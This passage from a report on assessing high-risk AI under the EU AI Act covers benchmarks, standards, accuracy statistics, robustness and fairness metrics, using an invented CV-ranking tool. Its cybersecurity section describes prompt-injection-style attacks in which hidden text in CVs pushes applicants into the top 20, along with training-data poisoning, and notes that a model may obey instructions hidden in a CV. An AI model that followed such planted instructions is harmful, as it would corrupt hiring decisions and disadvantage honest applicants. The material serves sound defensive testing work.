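| Measurement | Robustness (Article 15) | Change in the scores when the evaluator saves the same CVs in another format |
| Inspection of a process | Risk management throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Dated records of each risk, who dealt with it and when |
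| Human judgment | Acceptability of the risk that remains (Article 9) | A reasoned decision by a named person |

Article 9 appears twice because a single article can contain duties of different kinds. Human oversight under Article 14 needs all three checks. An evaluator can test whether the stop function works and inspect the records of recruiters' training, but must judge whether a recruiter with 200 applications and one free morning can realistically overrule the ranking. Data on how often recruiters open applications from outside the top 20 can help with that judgment, but they do not settle how often would be enough.

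### A catalogue of 66 checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) tries to turn all the main high-risk requirements into checks. It takes the seven requirements of the High-Level Expert Group as headings and adds quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It splits these 11 headings into 48 narrower requirements and attaches 66 verification activities, which come from international standards, data protection practice, a manual for auditors and research papers.

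The framework labels each activity by type and target. The type is either a control, which examines procedures, safeguards and documents, or a test, which tries out how the system behaves. The target can be the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. For example, the requirement for robustness to attack under Article 15 leads to red teaming, in which testers attack the system. The framework labels this a test of processes and the final product. Lawyers and engineers can use the labels to see what sort of evidence a company has and where it has none.

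The catalogue relies mainly on inspection. Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests, and 5 of those concern technical robustness and safety. Even the tests often only check that the provider has tested something. For fairness, the evaluator verifies that the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups, and a hiring tool could pass this check despite a very large difference between groups. For accuracy, the only activity under Article 15 checks calibration, meaning whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated tool can still find few of the suitable applicants. The framework would therefore give the hiring tool's provider a useful list of topics, but neither a metric like the hit rate nor a threshold.

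A legal reviewer would also have to separate legal duties from good practice. The catalogue includes an independent ethics committee, which comes from a UNESCO recommendation. It also lists users' informed consent under human oversight, although Article 14 does not require consent. Buscemi and colleagues describe their mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive and expect others to adapt it to particular sectors.

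The team tried its approach on a system under development with the Swedish vehicle maker Scania. The system uses machine learning to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside connected vehicles. For Article 15, the team ran early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with artificial data, including manipulated versions of the messages that keep a vehicle's clocks synchronised. When confidence in a detection is low, the system refers it to a person to check. The plan also includes a simpler, rule-based safeguard that takes over if the model fails.

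The case shows that the mapping can organise an engineering team's work, but not that the system meets Article 15, because the published table mixes completed steps with recommendations and contains no detection rates. For fairness, the team balanced the types of attack in its data. This is sensible engineering, but non-discrimination law protects people, and balancing attack types does not make any group of people better off. Vehicles are also an awkward example because the Act does not apply Articles 9 to 15 to them directly and leaves it to the EU's vehicle approval rules to take those requirements into account.

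### COMPL-AI and its 27 benchmarks

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) is the first large mapping from the Act's legal duties to technical tests for language models. It starts from six ethical principles in recital 27, groups the Act's provisions under them, and restates the provisions as properties that AI researchers already study. It then assigns benchmarks to these properties. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring.

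ETH Zurich's news article *How law-abiding is AI?* puts the number of requirements at 12. The paper describes 18, of which 12 have benchmarks (27 in total). Of the other six, explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) have no benchmarks because the researchers found no adequate way to measure them. Two more are forms in which the provider gives a general description of the model and reports its environmental impact. The last two summarise results from elsewhere in the suite.

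Robustness shows how the mapping works. The principle of technical robustness and safety leads to Article 15, among other provisions, and from there to a requirement called "robustness and predictability", which has five benchmarks. In one, the evaluator gives the model multiple-choice questions, repeats them with spelling mistakes, dialect or different wording, and records how much its performance changes.

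Some of the legal steps are weaker than the technical ones. For example, the requirement of corrigibility comes from Article 7, which lists what the Commission must consider before it adds uses to Annex III. That article places no duty on providers. An engineer who searches the Act for measurable words can easily miss this, which is a good reason to involve a lawyer in the first step.

Every benchmark yields a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The suite averages the scores without weighting at each level, on the grounds that the Act does not rank its requirements. The researchers applied it to 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama and Mistral, all long superseded. They could run at most 23 of the benchmarks. The table gives the range of scores for six requirements.

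| Requirement | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and predictability | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Resistance to cyberattack | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Absence of bias | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Avoiding harmful content | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Capable models did not necessarily do well on the other requirements. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.89 for capabilities and 0.50 for fairness, while Llama 2-70B scored 0.60 for capabilities and 0.63 for fairness. Small models were generally less robust. Guldimann and colleagues attribute the uneven results to developers concentrating on capabilities.

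Some scores do not distinguish between the models. All 12 received 1 for user privacy because the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them, and all received 0 for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark. These scores still count towards the averages. Mistral-7B reached 0.72 overall with only 0.40 for technical robustness and safety, partly because it received near-perfect marks for privacy and harmful content, as did every other model.

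The averaging method also affects the ranking. Yi-34B scores higher than Llama 2-13B (0.75 to 0.74) when scores are averaged over the principles, but lower (0.68 to 0.69) when they are averaged over the requirements. If a legal threshold fell between two such scores, the averaging method would determine which model passed.

COMPL-AI has no pass mark because, as Guldimann and colleagues explain, its scores cannot be translated into statements about compliance until there are concrete standards for compliance. In their view, however, none of the 12 models complied, mainly because the model developers had disclosed too little about training and data. A breach is easier to establish, since one missing document can be enough, whereas compliance means meeting every applicable duty. LatticeFlow AI (2024), the company that helped develop COMPL-AI, announced it as the first "EU AI Act Compliance Evaluation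 Framework" for generative AI, although a footnote in the paper warns that it is not official auditing software.

The developers are replacing much of the suite. According to the project's software page, *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, they have rebuilt it on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and are exchanging benchmarks that had become too easy or whose questions had leaked into training data. They also plan to cover the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The current list has new tests of honesty and factual accuracy but none for copyright, privacy or watermarks. Some old benchmarks are now scored differently, so the developers advise against comparing old and new scores, even for benchmarks with the same name.

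The suite would be of limited use to the provider of the hiring tool, even if the tool ran on one of these models, because COMPL-AI tests a model in isolation. One of its fairness benchmarks measures whether a model's guesses about people's income depend on their sex. Such a dependence might be a warning sign for recruitment, but the benchmark doesn't measure who ends up in the top 20.

### What harmonised standards are supposed to add

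Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission sends a request to a recognised standards organisation. For AI, it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards by consensus. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the law and its request and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal.

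The citation creates a presumption of conformity. Suppose a cited standard specified how providers of ranking tools should calculate a hit rate and what value it should reach. A provider that followed the standard would not have to show that its method suits Article 15, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so following a standard on accuracy would not be a defence against a claim of discrimination. Providers may use their own method instead, but then they have to justify it.

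For now, nearly all providers of high-risk systems are in that position. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, updated the request in June 2025, and that CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the new one of August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286, came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The others, including those meant to interpret Article 15, are still in development.

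The delay arose partly because the Commission made its first request before legislators had agreed on the final Act. The committee began interpreting a text that was still changing, and the revised request arrived a year after the Act's publication. Drafting by consensus is also slow, probably more so when the law uses words as open as "appropriate". To catch problems early, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and Commission representatives attend the committee's meetings.

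The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are still missing or turn out to be poor. The European Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would consider doing so to replace deficient standards.

### Private committees and public rights

A standard that set an acceptable difference between women's and men's scores would determine how much disadvantage women have to tolerate, unlike a standard for a plug, which settles a technical question. Members of a private committee would make that decision, and many of them work for companies that sell AI.

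Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, took this objection to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It relied on the 2016 *James Elliott* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argued that standard-setting must therefore meet EU law's requirements for openness. It called AI standard-setting unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

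Outsiders can see little of the standardisation work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that confidentiality requirements cover all ongoing projects. When the campaign group asked the responsible European Commission department for the experts' affiliations, the department said it held no documents showing them.

The Commission defended itself by pointing to its controls. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they involve small firms and civil society. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But the Commission also said that it has no power to interfere in technical content that matches the legal requirements. This weakens its control over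 thresholds, where control matters most, because very different thresholds could all match a requirement worded only as "appropriate".

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use its influence to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Two days later her office published the request under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission does not run the committees, so their effect depends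 on how hard it is willing to press CEN and CENELEC.

Defenders of standards also argue that a standard need not make the value choice. It can require the provider of a hiring tool to compare groups, report the difference and give reasons for accepting it, while legislators and courts decide how large a difference is acceptable. This would keep the committee's work closer to what engineers know.

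The answer is only partly convincing. Procedures also contain value choices. A standard that defined accuracy as agreement with past recruiters would favour employers' habits over applicants' chances, even if it set no threshold. And if a standard prescribes only a procedure, a provider could follow it, find a hit rate of 40%, write down some reasons and still claim the presumption of conformity. In practice, a private company would then make the value choice instead of a private committee, until an authority intervened. More openness would help under either approach, because outsiders need to see a value choice before they can object to it.

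### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgment

With a fixed threshold, a small provider would know when its tool was good enough, an employer could compare two products, and authorities in Germany and Spain would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

The same hit rate can be much harder to reach for one job than for another. The invented bar was 70%, or 14 suitable people among 20 interviewed. For a post with 25 suitable applicants out of 200, random selection finds 2.5 of them on average, so a tool that finds 14 does far better than chance. For a warehouse job with 100 suitable applicants out of 200, random selection already finds 10. A provider could therefore pass easily by choosing vacancies that attract many suitable people. To prevent this, the standard would have to fix the test data as well, and fixed test data go out of date quickly, as COMPL-AI's developers found within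 two years.

Case-by-case judgment can take such differences into account. In *MARLA*, Buscemi and colleagues expect much of conformity assessment to rely on it, because experts do not agree on what value of accuracy, robustness or bias amounts to compliance in a given context. However, it makes results harder to compare. One provider may settle on 70% and a competitor on 55%, each for respectable reasons, and an employer choosing between them would learn little from knowing that both had passed.

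Buscemi and colleagues hope that judgments will converge if assessors record their reasoning and share it with authorities and standards writers. Their pilots give only modest support for this. The pilots illustrate the model, but the researchers say they did not test whether using it improves outcomes. At the Luxembourg bank, testers found that the chatbot's safety filter rejected some legitimate questions about one community while accepting similar ones about another. The bank decided to correct this, but the Act did not require it to tell anyone. Other banks may well have the same fault without knowing it. Cost is another obstacle. Covenance had to pay for its own tests, which limited their scale, so shared evidence could end up reflecting what larger companies can afford.

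For accuracy in hiring, standardising the measurement without setting a pass mark is more promising at present. A standard could prescribe hit rate as the measure, require results for each group of occupations, and require a comparison with random selection and experienced recruiters on the same applications. Employers could then compare products, and a legal reviewer would have definite results to judge. Fixed pass marks make more sense where the requirement varies little between settings. A stop function, for example, should work every time, whether in a hospital or a personnel office. Similarly, COMPL-AI uses 74 questions to test whether a model will deny being human, and it is hard to think of a setting in which a score of 36% would be appropriate.

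## Testing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle", but it sets no numerical levels for them. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page leaves measurement methods to benchmarks whose development the Commission is supposed to encourage.

Recital 74 urges providers to avoid misleading statements when they declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, notes in its accuracy guide that the technical documentation must also cover accuracy for the particular groups on which the system is intended to be used.

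### Choices behind the three words

| Word in Article 15 | What the evaluator has to settle | One choice for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Which reference answer counts as right | An expert panel's verdict, "suitable" or "unsuitable" |
| Robustness | What has to stay stable, and under which changes | The same verdict when an applicant saves the CV in another format |
| Cybersecurity | The attacker's aim, knowledge and access | An applicant who hides text in a CV to reach the top 20 |

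Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observe in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider. A sensible choice depends on which errors do the most harm. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) compare a filter that selects videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should let through as few harmful videos as possible, even if it blocks many harmless ones. The shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves.

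Tamponi and colleagues distinguish what must be robust from what it must be robust to. The European standards bodies have adopted one technical report on robustness, which covers neural networks and defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No one can test a system under every circumstance, so the evaluator has to choose which ones to test. Tamponi and colleagues suggest basing this choice on the use case, the data and the type of model. For the hiring tool, the evaluator might test CVs with foreign degrees because of the use case, scans and two-column layouts because of the data, and, if the tool contains a language model, rewording that leaves the meaning intact.

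Nolte and colleagues use robustness for resistance to accidental disturbances and cybersecurity for resistance to deliberate interference. This distinction matters because the two duties are worded differently. Providers must make systems "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, whereas their security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

Article 15(5) covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's output, which probably includes job applicants who try to manipulate how their CVs are scored. A provider might argue that applicants are authorised because the employer invited them to upload a CV, but this argument is weak. The employer gave them permission only to apply for the job, and the article's list of attacks includes inputs designed to make a model err.

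### Accuracy on 1,000 applications

The provider of the hiring tool has already specified a hit rate for whole vacancies. Twenty vacancies are too few to reveal small changes in the tool's behaviour, so the evaluator also tests the tool on single applications. (All figures for the tool below are invented.) A panel of recruitment experts labels a large pool of applications, about half of them as suitable, and the evaluator draws 1,000 at random. The tool is right if it gives a suitable applicant at least 60 points or an unsuitable one fewer than 60. A tool that rejected everybody would therefore score only about 50%.

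The tool agrees with the panel on 910 applications, so its accuracy is 91%. Another random 1,000 would have given a slightly different result, and the evaluator can estimate how different:

standard error = √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

95% confidence interval = 91% ± 1.96 × 0.9 ≈ 89.2% to 92.8%

If the evaluator repeated the test with many fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the tool's true rate of agreement across the pool.

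Whether a system passes can depend on whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval is compared with the threshold. Suppose the test specification requires 90%. If the estimate is above 90% but the lower end is below it, the test has not ruled out a true rate of 89.5%. Article 15 has no rule on whether this uncertainty counts against the provider, so the specification should state in advance which of the two figures must meet the threshold.

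The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 applications are independent. If the evaluator had taken 50 applications from each of 20 vacancies, a tool that misinterpreted one job advertisement might have made many related errors. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between errors within a vacancy increases the variance by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 1,000 applications would then be equivalent to about 290 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 87.7% and 94.3%.

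### The same applications in another format

The evaluator now saves the same 1,000 CVs in another file format and runs the tool again. Sixty right answers become wrong and 10 wrong answers become right, which leaves 860 right answers, or 86%.

| | Right after reformatting | Wrong after reformatting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 850 | 60 | 910 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

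The two percentages alone don't show how many verdicts changed. A fall from 91% to 86% could mean that 50 right answers became wrong and no others changed. It could also mean that 140 right answers became wrong and all 90 wrong ones became right. The tool would then be much less stable, because the file format would have changed the verdict for 230 people.

Comparing each application with its own copy also gives a more precise result. If the format had no systematic effect, about 35 of the 70 changed verdicts would go in each direction. A split as uneven as 60 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. Comparing the split with chance in this way is called McNemar's test. The paired interval for the fall in accuracy runs from 3.4 to 6.6 percentage points, while treating the two runs as separate samples would give 2.2 to 7.8.

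Either interval would show a fall of five points, but a smaller fall may show up only in the paired interval. If 20 answers had become wrong and 5 had become right, the paired interval would show a fall of 0.5 to 2.5 points. The unpaired interval would include zero, so the provider could have reported "no significant change".

The evaluator should also score the unchanged files twice, because tools built on language models sometimes give different answers to identical input. If a verdict changes between two identical runs, the format did not cause that change.

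The statistics show that reformatting makes the tool less accurate. To judge whether the tool is robust enough for Article 15, a legal reviewer needs other facts, starting with who is affected. Suppose that in 48 of the 60 new errors, the tool rates a suitable applicant as unsuitable. If many of these applicants wrote their CVs with software for blind people, the provider also has a discrimination problem. The error count may also understate the harm, because an applicant whose score drops from 92 to 75 is still rated as suitable but may have lost an interview.

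The reviewer will also ask whether the provider could have foreseen the change. Here the provider clearly could have, because applicants choose their own file formats. A rare fault in one employer's scanner would be harder to foresee.

Finally, the reviewer needs to know what else the provider could do. It might convert every CV to plain text before scoring, offer applicants a form, or warn recruiters when a file looks garbled. If conversion cut the 60 new errors to 5 at little cost, the provider could hardly claim that the unconverted version was "as resilient as possible". If none of these measures helped, the provider could still restrict the accepted formats and tell employers why.

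The *Article 15* checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, separates these tasks in a similar way. It uses a yes-or-no item to check whether a provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests, but requires an assessment in context to decide whether the tests cover all relevant scenarios and whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use.

### When a test finds no failures

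The hiring tool is supposed to send unreadable files to a recruiter instead of giving them a low score. The evaluator draws 300 unreadable files at random from last year's applications, and the tool sends all of them to a recruiter. A tool that fails rarely could easily do the same, so this result does not show that the failure rate is zero.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The evaluator looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

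(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

If a system has no failures in *n* random trials, and *n* is reasonably large, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For example, no failures in 300 random trials means, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 1%.

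A bound of 1% may not be very reassuring. If employers receive 20,000 unreadable files a year, a 1% failure rate would give 200 people a low score because of a file error. The provider would need 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%. A single failure in the original 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to inputs like those the evaluator sampled. For example, files from last year's applicants are a reasonable guide to next year's, unless a popular CV website changes its export format. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting a statistical method for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The method is appealing because random sampling can explore a wide range of inputs.

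### Attackers who choose the input

Suppose one hidden phrase in 10,000 makes the hiring tool give full marks to any CV. An evaluator who tries 300 phrases at random has a 97% chance of missing it. If the evaluator misses it, the rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 1%, which is correct, since the true rate is 0.01%. But this limit is useless for judging security, because an applicant who finds the phrase can use it every time and post it online for others.

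A failure rate is an average over the inputs that turn up by chance. An attacker looks for the worst input, so the average offers little protection. Security testers instead report what they tried to achieve, what they knew about the system, how many attempts they had and how often they succeeded. Here is how such a report might look for the invented tool:

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge and access | Result |
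|---|---|---|
| Hidden text copied from the job advertisement | Has never seen the tool; one attempt per CV | 4 of 50 unsuitable applicants reach the top 20 |
| Hidden text improved by trial and error | Has a test account; 100 attempts per CV | 31 of 50 reach the top 20 |
| False ratings fed into the training data | Works for an employer that uses the tool; 500 ratings | No measurable effect from two methods in one week |

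The success rate rises from 8% to 62% when the attacker can practise. A legal reviewer would want to know how easily someone could get a test account, because a career coach with a free trial is a realistic attacker. The third result means only that these testers failed with these methods in a week, and later testers may know a better method.

Article 15 lists five kinds of threat: tampering with training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard from May 2026, sets out measures against each. Its testing chapter covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, the events that should trigger new tests, and criteria for accepting the results. AESIA's cybersecurity guide also starts from the attacks a system is likely to face, according to a summary on Mondaq,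 a legal news site.

The draft states that it does not guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a field that changes quickly, but it means two providers could follow the same standard and end up with quite different protection. An authority would have to read their justifications as well as their test results.

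### Errors that a confidence interval does not cover

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so a test result can have a very narrow interval even when the test measures the wrong thing.

Errors in the reference answers can make an accuracy score misleading. Suppose the provider had used past recruiters' decisions instead of a panel, and those recruiters had wrongly rejected 40 suitable older people among the 1,000 applicants. If a tool that repeated all 40 mistakes scored 91%, an otherwise identical tool that recognised the 40 as suitable would score 87%, and a provider that trusted these scores would sell the worse tool. Having experts judge the applications without seeing names, ages or photographs reduces the problem, but the experts may still share assumptions, for example about career gaps.

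Test data can also differ from the data a system handles in use. The hiring tool might be right about 94% of office applicants and 82% of applicants in skilled trades. If three quarters of the test applications are for office posts, its accuracy in the test is 91%. At a building firm where three quarters of the applicants are in the trades, its accuracy would be 85%. The 91% in the manual would not apply to that firm, even though the software has no fault.

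AESIA's accuracy guide requires test data that represent the system's intended purpose, but its own example shows how hard this is to define. In the example, the developers of a system that detects false complaints collect equal numbers of complaints from every part of Spain so that populous regions do not dominate. This helps in comparing regions, but the overall accuracy would give a small region as much weight as Madrid, so it would not predict how often the system errs nationally.

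A test can also overstate accuracy if some of the test applications were in the training data, because the tool may have memorised the answers. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 test applications were in the training data, and the tool is right about 198 of them. If its overall score is 91%, it is right about 712 of the other 800, so its accuracy on new applications is 89%. In AESIA's example, developers guard against this by computing a digital fingerprint of each text and checking that no fingerprint occurs in both the training and test sets. This check takes little computation and catches exact copies, but it would miss a CV to which the applicant had added one comma, because any change to the text produces a different fingerprint.

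Developers can cause a similar problem without any overlap. In its robustness guide, AESIA (2025) recommends setting targets, planning and running experiments, analysing and interpreting the results, and then deciding whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, developers make changes and repeat the process until it is. Such repetition is normal engineering, but each round on the same data makes the result less trustworthy. If 20 versions of a tool all had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors were independent, the best of them would score nearly 92% on 1,000 applications by luck alone. The provider should therefore reserve one sample for the final test. AESIA's accuracy guide also forbids developers to use test data when they adjust a model's settings.

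Public benchmarks have all these weaknesses and a more basic problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. A multiple-choice exam on employment law might be a valid test of legal knowledge but a poor test of fairness in hiring, whatever its title. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined this problem in a systematic review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The reviewers warn that where the link between a task and the property is weak, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading, and policy based on it would lack solid evidence. They also published a checklist for designers of new benchmarks.

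The review covers research benchmarks, most of which were not designed as evidence for regulators. Providers do reuse them for that purpose, however, and COMPL-AI built its mapping of the AI Act largely from existing benchmarks. A provider that cites a benchmark score under Article 15 should be able to explain why the tasks resemble what its system does. If the provider of the hiring tool cited a public reading-comprehension score, it would need to explain the resemblance at length.

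### The model and the system around it

Article 15 applies to AI systems, but much of the research on robustness tests models, a mismatch that Nolte and colleagues discuss. Besides its model, the hiring tool has a file reader that extracts the text of each CV, rules that turn scores into a ranking, and a screen that shows recruiters the result.

Suppose the file reader garbles 40 of the 1,000 CVs. The model finds no qualifications in them and rates all 40 applicants as unsuitable, which is right for 20 of them. On the 960 readable CVs, it is right 890 times. Testing the model on clean text would therefore give an accuracy of about 93%, against 91% for the whole tool. The difference is small, but 20 suitable people were rejected for a reason that no test of the model alone could have revealed.

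A model can also do worse in tests than the finished tool that contains it. For example, the model may obey instructions hidden in a CV, while the tool strips out invisible text before the model receives it. Testing only the model would then make the tool look weaker than it is. Evaluators need to test both the whole system, to see what happens to applicants, and each part, to help engineers find the causes of failures.

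Buscemi and colleagues' catalogue lists five tests for technical robustness and safety. Four of them cover more than the model, for example by applying extreme loads, deliberately introducing faults under realistic conditions, or simulating attacks. The fifth, a calibration check, applies only to the model.

The provider often buys the model from another company and cannot test it fully. For this situation, Heidemann, Herd and colleagues (2024), in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, propose a method from systems engineering. Each supplier states what it guarantees about its component and under which assumptions. The model's supplier might guarantee 93% accuracy on clean German text, and the provider of the hiring tool would have to show that its file reader delivers such text. If an applicant writes in English, the guarantee no longer covers the result. The method reveals gaps between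 suppliers, but somebody still has to test the assembled tool, because two components can each meet their guarantees and still fail together in a way neither supplier considered.

The draft security standard prEN 18282 has a similar limit. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional IT security to other rules, so a provider could comply with it fully and still lose its applicants' data through a stolen password.

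### Results that lapse after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If the provider replaces the model inside the hiring tool, the new version may still be right about 910 of the 1,000 applications, but not the same 910. For example, 45 right answers may have become wrong and 45 wrong ones right. The accuracy stated in the manual would still be correct, but 90 applicants would receive a different verdict. The paired comparison that revealed the effect of file formats would also reveal these changes, provided the evaluator has kept the individual answers.

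It is unclear whether such a tool still performs "consistently". Nolte and colleagues note that the Act does not define the word. A provider could reasonably take it to mean that overall accuracy stays stable, but an applicant whom the old version would have placed in the top 20 may disagree. The hiring tool's specification could settle the matter by limiting both the fall in accuracy and the share of verdicts that may change without a review.

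A provider that uses a general-purpose model over the internet may not know when its supplier has changed the model. The provider can ask for a fixed version, or rerun a small set of applications every day and compare the scores. Under AESIA's robustness guide, the provider should correct a system that falls below its documented levels. If it cannot, it should update the documentation and inform the deployers.

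Systems that keep learning after release need an additional check. If the hiring tool learned from interviews, it would get data only on the people it ranked in the top 20, and this data would rarely show that it had underrated someone else. Its errors could reinforce themselves while its measured accuracy among interviewees looked excellent. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. One way to detect them is to have recruiters read a few randomly chosen applications from further down the list.

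### Standards for measuring Article 15

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects on which it has requested standards. Cybersecurity is the furthest along. Its draft standard, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule, and publication is planned for January 2027.

Accuracy and robustness originally shared one document but now have separate parts. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) entry, from the Serbian standards institute, still lists "Accuracy and robustness" as the title of prEN 18229-2. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gave the same number to a standard on transparency. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entries from DIN, the German standards institute, show that work on the new accuracy and robustness parts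 began on 4 August 2026. The committee may be able to reuse earlier text, but it has less than 16 months before the high-risk rules apply to the hiring tool.

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation of the quality management standard on 19 October, but following that standard creates no presumption that a tool is accurate.

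According to Portail Qualité, international standards bodies have published a series on the robustness of neural networks and are drafting standards on testing AI and on measuring performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation. These documents may help an evaluator choose a metric, but international standards give no presumption of conformity unless the European standards bodies adopt them and the Commission cites them.

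In the meantime, Spain has the most detailed official guidance among these sources, though AESIA's guides are not binding and the agency plans to revise them as standards appear. The robustness guide describes a test for an example system that detects false complaints. Developers replace 5% of the words in each complaint at random and measure how much the output changes. The test takes little effort to run and repeat. However, random replacement produces sentences that nobody would write, and replacing a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a complaint, in which case the output should change. For the hiring tool, realistic changes such as a new file format or a synonym for a job title would be more informative.

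The planned European standards are unlikely to contain such a list for recruitment. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector". Tamponi and colleagues expect such general standards to leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. They propose adding field-specific standards and a shared collection of methods and benchmarks that providers could extend as they learn.

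The proposal is untested, and somebody would have to stop providers from filling the collection with tests that their own products pass. It would still suit hiring tools well, because they all have to handle much the same CV layouts, foreign degrees and hidden text, and each provider now has to draw up its own list.

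## Testing for bias and judging discrimination

The hiring tool could agree with the expert panel on 91% of applications, handle every file format and still give women fewer interviews than men. A statistician, an engineer and a lawyer might all call this bias but mean different things by it. Statistical bias is a systematic error, which the tool would have if it regularly underestimated how well women would do the job. A fairness metric is a number that compares groups, such as the gap between women's and men's selection rates. Unlawful discrimination is a conclusion that a court or authority reaches under a particular statute, usually after hearing why the employer used the tool.

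Each of these can occur without the others. A warehouse that needs people who can lift 30 kilograms will probably select more men than women and score poorly on a fairness metric, but the requirement is lawful if the job really involves such lifting. An employer that turns down one applicant because she is pregnant breaks the law, and no group statistic would reveal it. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) traces misunderstandings between lawyers and computer scientists to the unclear overlap between these ideas. It argues that both professions often leave their value judgments unstated.

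### Three fairness metrics that conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines several fairness metrics for software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The table applies three of them to a tool that recommends applicants for interview.

| Metric | What must be equal in both groups | Who has reason to care |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | The share of all applicants whom the tool selects | A group that gets few interviews |
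| Equal error rates | The share of qualified applicants whom the tool misses, and the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects | A qualified person whom the tool overlooks |
| Equal predictive value | The share of selected applicants who are qualified | A recruiter who relies on the recommendation |

The metrics became controversial through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both were right. ProPublica had compared error rates and Northpointe predictive values, and Chouldechova showed that the two are linked:

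false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × (1 − *m*)

In hiring, *p* is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, *v* is the predictive value, and *m* is the miss rate, the share of qualified applicants the tool does not select. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it selects.

The formula follows from counting applicants. Out of *N* applicants, *pN* are qualified, and the tool selects (1 − *m*)*pN* of them. For each qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* unqualified ones. The false positive rate is the number of unqualified people selected divided by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − *p*)*N*.

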